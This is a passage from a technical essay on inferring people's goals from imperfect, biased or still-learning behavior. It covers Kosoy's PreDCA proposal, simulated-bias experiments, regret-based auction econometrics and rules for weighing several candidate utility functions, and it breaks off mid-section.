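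The same critic had earlier argued, more hopefully, that a preference for simple goals would filter out biases, because including them makes a goal more complex. In the critic's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "Pick red things" is a simpler and more natural goal than a list of those four items in order, so the preference helps rule out goals that merely list what someone did. But if Alice wants ripe food and uses color as a quick test, "pick red things" is only her shortcut, and preferring simple goals leads us to mistake it for her goal.

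Including a bias makes a goal longer, but simplicity filters out the bias only if it adds more to the length than to g. For the clerk, with a uniform baseline, that means a bias that takes more than 44 bits to state. Many familiar biases, such as "keep the default" or "take the first one on the list", can be stated, at least roughly, in far fewer bits.

Simplicity can also favor a wrong goal when nobody has made a mistake. A commenter on PreDCA compared two goals: happiness as measured by certain chemical states of the brain, and happiness as people would understand it on reflection. Putting everyone's brain in a vat of pleasant chemicals would satisfy only the first. But an ordinary life may serve both about equally well, and the chemical goal is probably shorter to state, so Kosoy's rule would rank it higher. If the chemical goal took 100 bits to state and the reflective goal took 300,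 the reflective goal would need a g 200 bits higher to tie.

The claim "about equally well" is doubtful. People turn down euphoric drugs and sit up all night with sick relatives. If some simple policy, such as taking a drug every day, produces more of the chemical state than an ordinary life does, then g for the chemical goal is low, however briefly that goal can be stated. It is not obvious that such a policy exists, since heavy drug use often goes badly even when judged only by how much of the chemical state it produces.

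Options that nobody has yet had are more worrying. Most people would probably refuse the vat, and their full policies include that refusal. But the refusal affects the score only to the extent that the prior makes such an offer likely. If the prior probability of the offer is one in a billion, refusing barely lowers a person's score under the chemical goal, so it is hardly any evidence against that goal, even though a powerful assistant could actually make the offer.

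### Simulated people with known biases

To measure how much damage biases do, experimenters need to know what the person really wants. *Human irrationality* points out that they can't learn this from real people without first making assumptions about those people's biases, and wrong assumptions would go unnoticed. The main experiments therefore use simulated people.

Shah and colleagues placed their simulated people on grids of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or a penalty on seven of the squares. They simulated an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it, one that was underconfident about this, and two hyperbolic discounters. The naive discounter gives in to temptation it didn't foresee, while the sophisticated one foresees temptation and plans around it. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The researchers inferred the rewards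 from behavior, planned the best route for those rewards, and measured how much of the largest possible true reward that route collected.

The experiments compared four methods. Two assumed a fixed model of the person, one optimal and the other Boltzmann. The third used 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how the person plans. The fourth had no known rewards and started from an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the behavior. All four used a neural network as the planner.

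| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Start from optimal and adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
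| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

Learning the planner helped on average, but much of the loss came from the neural network. With an exact planner in its place, inference from the optimal person's behavior recovered 98.1% of the reward. Without any model of their biases, the exact planner also recovered 96% to 99% from four of the five noise-free biased people and 87.5% from the short-sighted one. Shah and colleagues suggest that these scores are high because an observer who finds the single best square in these grids can collect nearly all the reward, and most of the biased people eventually got there. So a bias that changes where someone ends up, like the clerk's, would do more harm.

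A variation on the last method produced the result most relevant to Kosoy's approach. When the researchers didn't start from an optimal planner, the share of reward recovered fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, and with a different training procedure it fell from 85.0% to −3.9%. Without some assumption of competence, the inferred rewards were worthless, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

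*Human irrationality* reports larger losses from the wrong model. Its simulated people had biases such as optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could leave the observer worse off than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, still did better than one that made the Boltzmann assumption.

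An observer can learn more from a correctly modeled bias than from rational behavior. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the reward, so an observer learned about 0.006 of the two bits needed to identify it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to her, so the observer learned a full bit. Kosoy's rule doesn't allow this kind of inference because it uses how well a person does by each goal but doesn't model how the person's mistakes would change with the goal.

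In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) instead inferred biases from known rewards. Their simulated drivers need a little mental effort to attend to each object, so they plan with a simplified picture of the road. Some also have a bias toward ignoring ice. A driver with a moderate bias crosses one ice patch but avoids a second, while a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars. An observer who assumed that the strongly biased driver had noticed all the ice might conclude that the driver hardly minded a crash.

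Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers making 125 trips each, and could estimate a bias toward ignoring traffic cones more accurately than one toward ignoring parked cars. Hitting a parked car is bad enough that drivers tend to notice the cars despite the bias, so their behavior shows less of it.

### What explicit models of bias require

Modeling a bias explicitly would solve the clerk's problem if someone knew to include flattery. The Future of Life Institute describes how Evans and Stuhlmüller do this for common patterns such as time inconsistency. But the observer might model the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night,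 and an assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

Horter and colleagues note that giving less weight to every choice made in a situation that invites bias also discards the choices of people who resisted the bias. If the clerk turned down one flatterer after reading the application carefully, that decision would be better evidence of his goals than a dozen easy ones.

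Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without an error model. Their method came close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test, and in principle it can learn from gestures as well as from attempts to reach a goal. It needs many examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind it, and the people it later observes must behave like the people in those examples. To use it for the clerk, someone would have to label past shortlists with what each clerk really wanted. If the people writing the labels also had a weakness for flattery, the network would learn to treat flattery as a goal.

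## Advertisers in an unfamiliar auction: competence as low regret

A newcomer to a town chooses between two restaurants. Based on reviews, she expects dinner to be worth 0.6 at the bistro and 0.5 at the diner, so she picks the bistro. Dinner is actually worth 0.3 at the bistro and 0.9 at the diner. Her choice loses 0.6 in actual value, but it loses nothing relative to her beliefs, because she expected the diner to be worse.

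An observer who assumes that she knew how good the food was at both restaurants will conclude that she prefers bad food. But her beliefs were reasonable, and in most towns with reviews like these the bistro would have been the better choice. So it makes more sense to judge her competence over all the towns she could have been in than by one dinner. The agency score does this by using expected utility under a prior, but someone has to choose which towns the prior includes and how much weight each gets.

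If she eats out every night, an observer can postpone that decision. Suppose she loses 0.6 on the first night, tries the diner on the second and goes there from then on. Her average regret over 100 dinners is 0.006. The observer need only assume that she learns well enough for her average regret to become small, and doesn't have to know what she believed when she arrived.

### Bidding for clicks

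*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) uses this assumption to infer how much a click is worth to companies that advertise on a search engine. Each search triggers an auction for the ad positions on the results page. The search engine ranks the ads by bid times a quality score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its position. Under these rules, an advertiser can often make more profit by bidding less than a click is worth to it, so the bids don't directly reveal the values.

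Economists usually infer advertisers' values from their bids by assuming an equilibrium, in which each advertiser's bids are the best response to everyone else's. This assumption is hard to believe in a market where new campaigns start every day. Nekipelov and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that an advertiser does nearly as well as it would have done by holding the best single bid throughout. They also assume that advertisers understand the rules and that the value of a click stays fixed, but they assume nothing about how advertisers learn or what they expect their competitors to do.

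Let *v* be the value of a click and ε the advertiser's regret. For any fixed bid *b*, the auction records show how many more clicks the ad would have received, ΔP(*b*), and how much more they would have cost, ΔC(*b*). The assumption is that, for every *b*,

*v* × ΔP(*b*) ≤ ΔC(*b*) + ε

In other words, the extra clicks would have been worth at most ε more than they cost. Here are two invented advertisers, with clicks and costs per 1,000 searches:

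| | Clicks | Cost, first advertiser | Cost, second advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $100 | $100 |
| Low bid throughout | 60 | $48 | $20 |
| High bid throughout | 150 | $200 | $180 |

If the first advertiser had always bid low, it would have lost 40 clicks and saved $52. If it had always bid high, it would have gained 50 clicks for another $100. Assuming it has no regret, a click is therefore worth between $1.30 and $2 to it. If we allow $20 of regret, the range widens to between $0.80 and $2.40. The data therefore yield a set of possible pairs (*v*, ε) of value per click and regret, which Nekipelov and colleagues prove is always convex.

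For the second advertiser, the low bid implies a value of at least $2 and the high bid a value of at most $1.60, so every value leaves some regret. Regret is smallest, at about $8.90, for a value of $1.78. Like Afriat's index for shoppers, this minimum is the least waste consistent with any of the goals considered.

To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value with the smallest regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. For the second advertiser this is again $1.78. At that value, it earned about $78 and the best fixed bid would have earned about $87, a regret of 10%. The weaker assumption doesn't require much more data, because the error in the estimated set shrinks almost as fast as an equilibrium method's error as the number of auctions grows.

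They applied this to one week of Bing data from nine advertising accounts in the same industry. The accounts' bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that software was setting them. Each account had many listings, each with its own bid. In almost 30% of an account's listings, some value explained the bids with practically no regret. In the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. The average bid was about 60% of the inferred value, so treating bids as values would have given estimates about 40% too low.

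Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. In one listing with higher regret, for example, the bid was still rising. But an advertiser who wanted to outrank a particular rival could also show high regret, and nobody knew the advertisers' true values, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The method also allows only one kind of goal, the value of clicks minus their cost, which rules out contrived goals.

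### Players with known values

Nisan and Noti (2016) assigned players' values themselves in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, so they could check the estimates. They had 120 people play in groups of five for 25 minutes, with an auction every second. Each player had a random value per click of between 21 and 45 coins. The players never settled into an equilibrium and changed their bids more often as time went on, but their regret fell. The regret-based estimates were at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods, even under payment rules that made bidding one's true value the best strategy, where an equilibrium method should do especially well.

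The assumption of low regret failed for some players. In the second half of the game, players with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Because Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, differences in education or ability can't explain this. The low-value players bid too much, perhaps because they were frustrated at repeatedly getting the worst positions, even though their values didn't justify bidding for better ones. Every method estimated these players' values badly.

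Overbidding is a systematic error that looks like a higher value per click. If these players also enjoyed winning, some of the overbidding may not have been an error. Nisan and Noti suggest correcting the estimates for this bias, which would mean adding an error model.

### Averaging over possible worlds

The auction records showed what other bids would have earned. Most of life leaves no such records, so a general measure of competence has to specify the possible worlds and their weights. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) does this with a formula that scores a policy π by

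Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_μ(π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V_μ(π) is the expected reward that the policy π collects in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

These weights are controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a reason for weighting the environments this way. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, points out that shorter programs deserve more weight when they serve as answers, but here they serve as questions, and longer programs are harder questions.

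Equal weights don't work either. Hibbard proves that every agent earns the same average reward across all environments of a given finite size that never return to an earlier state. Across that whole collection, the past doesn't help predict the future, so learning is useless. He also shows that the choice of programming language matters a lot. For any environment, someone can design a language in which its program is the single digit 1. That environment then gets half the weight, and an agent's score is essentially half its reward there.

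Leike and Hutter prove that when the worlds include every computable environment, no policy does at least as well as another in every world and better in some. For any two policies that behave differently, in some world the first does well and the second does badly. Comparing policies this way would avoid weights, but it would not rank any policy above another.

Kosoy's ADAM infers the prior along with the goal, so the weights aren't fixed in advance. It can therefore score the newcomer on beliefs about restaurants that resemble her own, rather than on someone else's, as Legg and Hutter's measure would.

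#### Good on average, bad in one world

A strategy can do well on average under a prior and still have high regret in some worlds. Suppose the newcomer will stay for 20 dinners. Dinner at the bistro is certainly worth 0.6, while dinner at the diner has a 99% chance of being worth 0.5 and a 1% chance of being worth 0.9.

| Policy | Total regret if the diner is worth 0.5 | Total regret if the diner is worth 0.9 | Average under the prior |
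|---|---|---|---|
| Never try the diner | 0 | 6.0 | 0.060 |
| Try the diner first, then go to the better one | 0.1 | 0 | 0.099 |

Never trying the diner is better on average, but if the diner is excellent, someone who never tries it has high regret every night and never finds out. If she were staying for 34 dinners or more, trying the diner would also be better on average.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for guarantees of the second kind, in which an agent's behavior approaches the best possible in whichever world is real. Kosoy wants this because an agent lives in only one world, and it can do well on average but badly in that one. People can write code and design rockets even though evolution selected them for gathering berries and running away from lions, which she sees as a hint that they meet some standard like this.

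### Beliefs that excuse any behavior

If competence depends on a person's prior, a strange enough prior can make any behavior look competent. Suppose a man eats at the bistro every night because he is 99% sure that a single dinner anywhere else would ruin his life. If the bistro is worth 0.3 and a ruined life is worth 0, dinner elsewhere has an expected value of at most 0.01, so staying is optimal. As long as he stays, his experience can't change his mind, because his dinners at the bistro would be the same whether or not he was right.

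Leike and Hutter make AIXI misbehave in the same way. They take any computable policy and define a world that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, then never rewards it again. They call a prior dogmatic if it puts nearly all its weight on this world. Under that prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. When AIXI has to predict a string of bits, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing.

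They also prove that the programming language can be chosen so that doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum Legg–Hutter score. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic-prior theorem to classes of environments that don't contain their own weighted average, so the problem isn't specific to the class that Leike and Hutter used.

Kosoy's reply is to penalize the prior for its complexity. A dogmatic prior has to specify the policy it protects, so if the policy takes 50 bits to describe, the prior takes about 50 bits more than an ordinary one. ADAM subtracts those bits, so explaining the policy with a dogmatic prior doesn't raise its score. Doing nothing takes only a few bits to describe, so a prior that protects it incurs only a small penalty. But the score can't exceed the policy's description complexity, so it is also only a few bits.

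The penalty has to include the length of the prior's description. Kosoy's first definition measured the prior's distance from a default prior, which seems too lenient. A prior that leaves 1% of its weight on the default and puts the rest on the ruinous world is at most about 6.6 bits from the default, even if the policy it protects takes a million bits to describe.

#### Fear and dislike

The complexity penalty rules out contrived beliefs, but many mistaken beliefs are simple. Suppose two men refuse to fly. The first would gain 10 points from a safe trip and lose 2,000 in a crash. He mistakenly believes the plane has a 1% chance of crashing, so he expects to lose about 10 points by flying. The second knows that flying is safe and dislikes it by 10 points. Each would fly if someone paid him money worth slightly more than 10 points, and neither would fly for less.

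An assistant should show the first man the safety record and book the second a train ticket. But ADAM scores the two explanations almost equally, as with the woman who carried water from a well, so an observer would have to tell which explanation fits each man from how he reacts to new information.

If the first man's fear is dogmatic, even that fails. He expects to see reassuring statistics whether or not his own flight would crash, so they don't reduce his fear. He then behaves on the ground just as he would if he disliked flying.

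### People who are still learning

An assistant often meets people before they know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulates a person who repeatedly asks for one of several options with unknown payoffs. The assistant decides which option the person gets, and only the person sees the payoff.

If people know what they want and make only occasional mistakes, the assistant can give them whatever they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose the newcomer has one unlucky dinner at the diner and starts asking for the bistro. The assistant keeps booking the bistro, so she learns nothing more about the diner, and both may be stuck with the worse restaurant permanently. A better assistant sometimes books each restaurant regardless of what she asks for, but does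 so less and less often. If she asks most often for whichever restaurant has been better so far, their average regret shrinks to zero.

In the experiments, the person had four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much total reward the assistant added or lost when it knew how the person learned, and when it wrongly assumed that the person already knew the best option but sometimes chose another by mistake.

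| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant knows how they learn | Assistant assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option that paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Noisily favors options that could still prove good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

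The wrong assumption made help worse than no help in four of the five cases. For three of the five learners, it also left the observer with a worse estimate of the payoffs after five choices than its prior.

The best learner was harder to help than some worse ones. A person who repeats an option after a payoff and otherwise switches never settles on the best option, so they do poorly alone. But the assistant can tell from each request whether the last round paid, so it can choose almost as well as if it saw the payoffs. Kosoy's score wouldn't capture this, because it measures how well a policy does and not how much an assistant can learn from it. Chan and colleagues tested only simple programs as learners and leave real people to future work.

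Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, show that a learner's early choices can reveal how much better one option is than another, because a learner drops a bad option sooner than a mediocre one. Someone who already knows the best option always takes it, so their choices show only which option is best.

One of the learners they study keeps trying all the options in turn. It drops an option when that option's average payoff falls far enough below the highest average, and the required gap shrinks as evidence accumulates. An observer who knows this rule can estimate how much worse an option is from when the learner drops it. In a run of 10,000 choices with payoffs between 0 and 1, an option dropped after 500 tries is about 0.38 worse than the best, and one dropped after 2,000 tries is about 0.19 worse.

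Efficient learners reveal less about the value of bad options because they try them less often. Guo and colleagues prove that an observer's error in estimating an option's value can't generally shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. Halving the error requires four times as many tries, and each try of a bad option adds to the learner's regret.

Low regret alone isn't enough for such estimates. Someone could try options at random for a fixed period, then keep the one with the best average. Over a long enough run, their average regret becomes as small as we like. But the length of the trial period doesn't depend on the payoffs, so we can't use it to infer how far apart the payoffs are. This agrees with the later result by Abdel Sadek and colleagues that shrinking regret alone identifies at most the best action. The auction researchers could get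 dollar values from low regret because they knew what each bid would have cost and how many clicks it would have brought.

Guo and colleagues also tested their method on simulated searches for the best way to charge a battery, using payoffs based on real experiments. The method's estimates improved as the searches went on. Applying the method to people would require knowing how they learn. People also choose partly at random, which Guo and colleagues leave as an open problem.

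### Choices that can't be undone

Learners can reach low regret only if they can recover from their mistakes. Suppose a person must go through one of two doors, and each locks behind them. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A person who picks the left door with probability *p* has an average regret of 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, so their regret is at least 0.5 in one of them. More time doesn't help, because the door has already locked by the time the person learns which world they are in. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls such situations traps, and most proofs of low regret assume that there are none.

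A weaker standard compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current situation. Leike and Hutter discuss a standard of this kind that some agents can meet in every computable world. But an agent can meet this standard by falling into a trap, since nothing it could do there would be much better. The known agent that meets it must also take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Someone who refuses to eat an unfamiliar mushroom has higher regret in the worlds where it is delicious and safe, but we wouldn't call them incompetent.

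Even without traps, learning can take too long. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal that gives a reward only for the right password. A 20-bit password is very short, but finding it can take about a million attempts. She suggests treating such information as chance, so that an agent can count as competent without learning it.

One of her proposals for handling traps starts from actions already known to be safe. By exploring these, the agent may discover that other actions are safe, and exploring those may reveal more. An observer then compares the agent with the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent could have discovered this way. By this standard, the person who leaves the mushroom alone can have low regret. However, with a realistic range of possible worlds, an agent can establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

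The alternative is to go back to average performance under the person's prior, which is defined even when there are traps. Finding the policy with the best average can then be computationally intractable, even with only a few possible worlds, so people will often fall short of it. The observer also has to account for the person's beliefs, which behavior may not reveal. A patient who turns down an operation may overestimate the risk or may not want the life it would give them, and because they won't face the same choice a hundred times, the observer may not be able to tell which.

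## An assistant that must act on several candidate utility functions

An observer can leave the patient's reasons for refusing the operation unresolved, but an assistant that manages the patient's care has to act. Kosoy has proposed an assistant for such situations. She first called it PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and now calls it Computational Superimitation. To superimitate someone is to pursue their goals much more effectively than they do.

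### Finding the user and the user's goals

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines what the assistant would do. For each hypothesis about the world, it would:

1. find all the agents in that world
2. identify which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one
3. infer the user's utility function

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to judge what happens in that world.

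PreDCA stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent who could have prevented the assistant from existing, which might include an electrician who could have cut the power to the lab. Kosoy later narrowed the search to the agent who affects the assistant, and responds to it, most quickly and directly in its first moments. This would be the user if the assistant starts up in a room where the user can read everything on its screen and a camera records the user.

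The assistant would infer the user's goals as they were before it could influence them. This removes the motive for manipulation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because an assistant that gave the user a new craving would get no credit for satisfying it. The assistant would still use the user's full policy, read from the user's program. A commenter asked what would happen if someone destroyed or faked evidence about the past. The reply was that a sufficiently capable assistant would probably find other traces, but nobody offered a bound on how much evidence could be lost.

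To find agents, the assistant needs a test for which programs the universe is running. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, provides the theory behind the test. Roughly, a computation is running if something physical depends on its result, as a calculator's display depends on the value of 7 × 9. Under the original version, the assistant would have ignored any wish that a computation not run, such as a wish to prevent a simulation of someone in pain. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that remove this limitation. If two programs always give opposite results, the test may still count both as running when only one is, because anything that depends on one also depends on the other.

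The proposal is still a sketch. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes it as one candidate protocol from her research group, CORAL. She hopes to build a superintelligent system on it eventually, but only after researchers have developed the theory much further and tested its assumptions on small models. Even then, she would build it only if other projects were about to build an unsafe system and refused to pause.

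### Improving on someone whose goals are unclear

When she introduced PreDCA, Kosoy suspected that a finite agency score, which every human has, makes a person's utility function somewhat ambiguous. She thought the assistant could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, or perhaps by a risk-averse method. A dilemma she acknowledges makes this harder, since only a near-perfect agent reveals its goals exactly, but nobody can improve on such an agent.

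Suppose a woman gets 90 of the 100 points her options allow. An assistant with the same options perfectly pursues the goal it has inferred, but that goal is slightly wrong. It earns only 88 points by her real goal, so she is better off without its help. If she were getting 60 points, the assistant would have more room to improve on her result, but it would also have weaker evidence of what she wants.

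Kosoy's way out is to give the assistant an advantage the user lacks. If its options are worth up to 150 points and it still loses 12% by pursuing the wrong goal, it earns 132. She considers three kinds of advantage:

- The assistant takes the user's place, with additional actions and observations. But if the user values enjoying a concert, the assistant might arrange to have the experience itself, which isn't the same thing.
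- The assistant acts alongside the user and sees everything the user sees. If the user's utility depends only on what they observe, the best plan may be to feed them pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how anyone could build an assistant that sees everything a person sees.
- The assistant has better computing hardware, so it can run the user's computations faster or run ones the user can't run at all.

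She prefers the third because she wants the assistant to reason better than the user, as well as have more information, while starting from the same beliefs. By her criterion, an aligned assistant maximizes the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs, and does better than the user because it has more evidence and computing power. For the man who overestimates the risk of flying, such an assistant could read the safety records and book the flight, unless his fear is too dogmatic for evidence to change.

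The example with 150 points assumes that the assistant still loses only 12% when it has new options. That may be optimistic, since a person's past choices are least informative about options they never had, such as a cheap ticket for the driver who never takes the ferry. An assistant with more power can help more, but it also faces more cases where the candidate utility functions disagree.

### How the candidates multiply as competence falls

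Suppose two roads are worth *a* and *b* to a driver, each somewhere between 0 and 1, and she always takes the first. If she is perfectly competent, *a* is at least as large as *b*, which rules out half of all possible pairs. If her choice may fall short of the best by up to 0.1, *a* is at least *b* − 0.1, which rules out only 40.5% of the pairs. If it may fall short by up to 1, her choice rules out no pairs.

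Observing a second driver can help if we already have a perfect one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who watches an optimal expert and less skilled people with the same goal. The observer knows a limit on how much worse each of them does than the expert. If the second driver always takes the other road and does at most 0.1 worse than the first, *a* must be between *b* and *b* + 0.1.

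| Largest possible shortfall | Pairs left after watching one imperfect driver | Pairs left after watching a perfect driver and an imperfect one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

In both columns, more candidates remain as the allowed shortfall grows. The less skilled person's behavior adds information only if it differs from the expert's and does nearly as well. In that case, their choices show that the actions the expert avoids can't be much worse. Poiani and colleagues also prove that estimating this smaller set is never easier than estimating the set for the expert alone. It can take far more data if the less skilled people often act at random.

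An assistant will rarely have a perfect human to watch. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop that requirement. They keep every reward function under which each observed person falls short of the best by no more than that person's limit, so each additional person can only shrink the set. They also bound how badly a surviving reward function can rate the truly best policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most

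distance from the best behavior + allowed shortfall

For several people, the bound uses the mixture of them that gives the smallest total. The distance adds up the differences in how often the mixture and the best policy take each action in each situation. If someone behaves optimally 90% of the time, the distance is 0.2, because the other 10% counts both as time missing from some actions and as time added to others. Adding an allowed shortfall of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.25.

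Kim and colleagues also prove that people who are all far from optimal can be enough if their mistakes differ in the right ways. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew only one. As the number of people rose from 1 to 20, the average shortfall of the best policy under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method from the Boltzmann family, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained on demonstrations from all five with the new method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32% across runs with different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

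The method doesn't correct for biases that everyone shares. If all 20 people had missed the same shortcut, watching more of them wouldn't have revealed it. The method also needs a limit on each person's shortfall. A limit that is too low can exclude the person's real goal, and one that is too high excludes little. When nobody knows the right limit, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous one and tightening it while checking how well the results hold up.

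Even then, the set includes useless candidates, such as a reward that is the same everywhere. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function under which the observed people beat a poor baseline policy, such as acting at random, by the largest margin. This method resembles Kosoy's comparison with a baseline, but it measures how much better the people do rather than how few policies match them. It also makes the people look as good as the limits allow, so it could treat a mistake they all make as something they want.

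### A week off

The assistant can weigh several candidate utility functions instead of selecting one. Suppose it must book a woman's week off, and three candidate goals remain: finishing her novel, resting, and seeing her family. Under Kosoy's rule, their log weights are each one bit below the last, so their relative weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The assistant can book a strict writing retreat, a quiet seaside hotel with a desk, or a stay at her parents' house.

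| | Writing (4/7) | Rest (2/7) | Family (1/7) | Expected utility | Weighted product | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing retreat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Seaside hotel | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Parents' house | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the assistant acts on the most likely candidate utility function, it books the retreat, which is worthless to her if she wanted either of the other two things. Maximizing expected utility leads it to choose the hotel, as does weighted Nash bargaining, which raises each of the three utilities to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. If it instead makes the worst outcome as good as possible, it chooses her parents' house.

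A risk-averse assistant could instead minimize the largest loss over the candidates, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. When the task is to plan for someone, the loss is regret. The hotel's regret is 0.3 if she wants to write, because the retreat would have been worth 1 and the hotel is worth 0.7. It is also 0.3 if she wants to see her family, and 0 if she wants to rest. Her parents' house has a regret of 0.5 if she wants to write, so this rule picks the hotel. Kosoy's phrase "a risk-averse method" therefore doesn't determine which trip to book.

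Her other suggestion, to settle the ambiguity arbitrarily, is harmless only when the best action is nearly the same under every candidate. Here, an arbitrary choice of candidate could lead to any of the three bookings.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the goals. A different language could shorten the description of the family goal by ten bits relative to the others. That goal would then have over 99% of the weight, and both expected utility and Nash bargaining would pick her parents' house. The two worst-case rules don't use the weights, so this wouldn't affect them, but they depend heavily on which candidates the assistant considers.

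### Putting the goals on one scale

Behavior doesn't determine the scale of a utility function, so suppose we multiply the family goal's utilities by five and leave the others unchanged. Expected utility is now higher for her parents' house than for the hotel, at 0.79 to 0.74. The rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum utility now favors the hotel, whose minimum is 0.7, while the house's is still 0.5. Each of these two rules now recommends what the other did before, although nothing about the woman has changed. The regret rule also switches to her parents' house.

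Kosoy says the assistant would normalize utility functions from different hypotheses before combining them, but doesn't say how. One common method gives each goal's best option a 1 and its worst a 0. With the three trips, the hotel and the retreat then tie at an expected utility of 0.57, and her parents' house gets 0.35. Suppose there is also a fourth trip, on which she would lose her manuscript, that scores −99 for writing and 0 for the other goals. Nobody would book it, but it stretches the writing scale so much that the other trips score almost the same on writing. Expected utility then narrowly favors her parents' house.

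Choosing weights for a range of reward functions raises a similar problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a common choice, weighting all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 equally, gives some behaviors more weight than others.

Suppose a driver can turn left to one destination or right to a junction that leads to two others. If the value of each destination is equally likely to be anything in the same range, and the roads themselves are worth nothing, then each destination has a one in three chance of being best. So before anyone observes the driver, there is a two in three chance that she prefers to turn right. Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that make every policy that doesn't choose at random equally likely. They then average the reward functions that fit the behavior.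 Planning for this average is the same as maximizing expected utility over those functions, so the planner needs only one reward function.

Neutrality about policies may not be the right kind of neutrality. For example, if the driver's two destinations on the right are entrances to the same park, the extra junction is no reason to expect her to turn right.

Kosoy also suggests a vote, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability. A vote needs no common scale, since it uses only the order of the options under each goal. But the retreat is best for the writing goal, which has more than half the weight, so the retreat wins even though the hotel would be nearly as good for writing and far better for the other goals.

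### What counts as no agreement

Nash bargaining doesn't depend on the units either, because multiplying one goal's utilities by five multiplies every option's product by the same factor. It does require a disagreement point, which is the outcome that results if the bargainers can't agree. The general formula is

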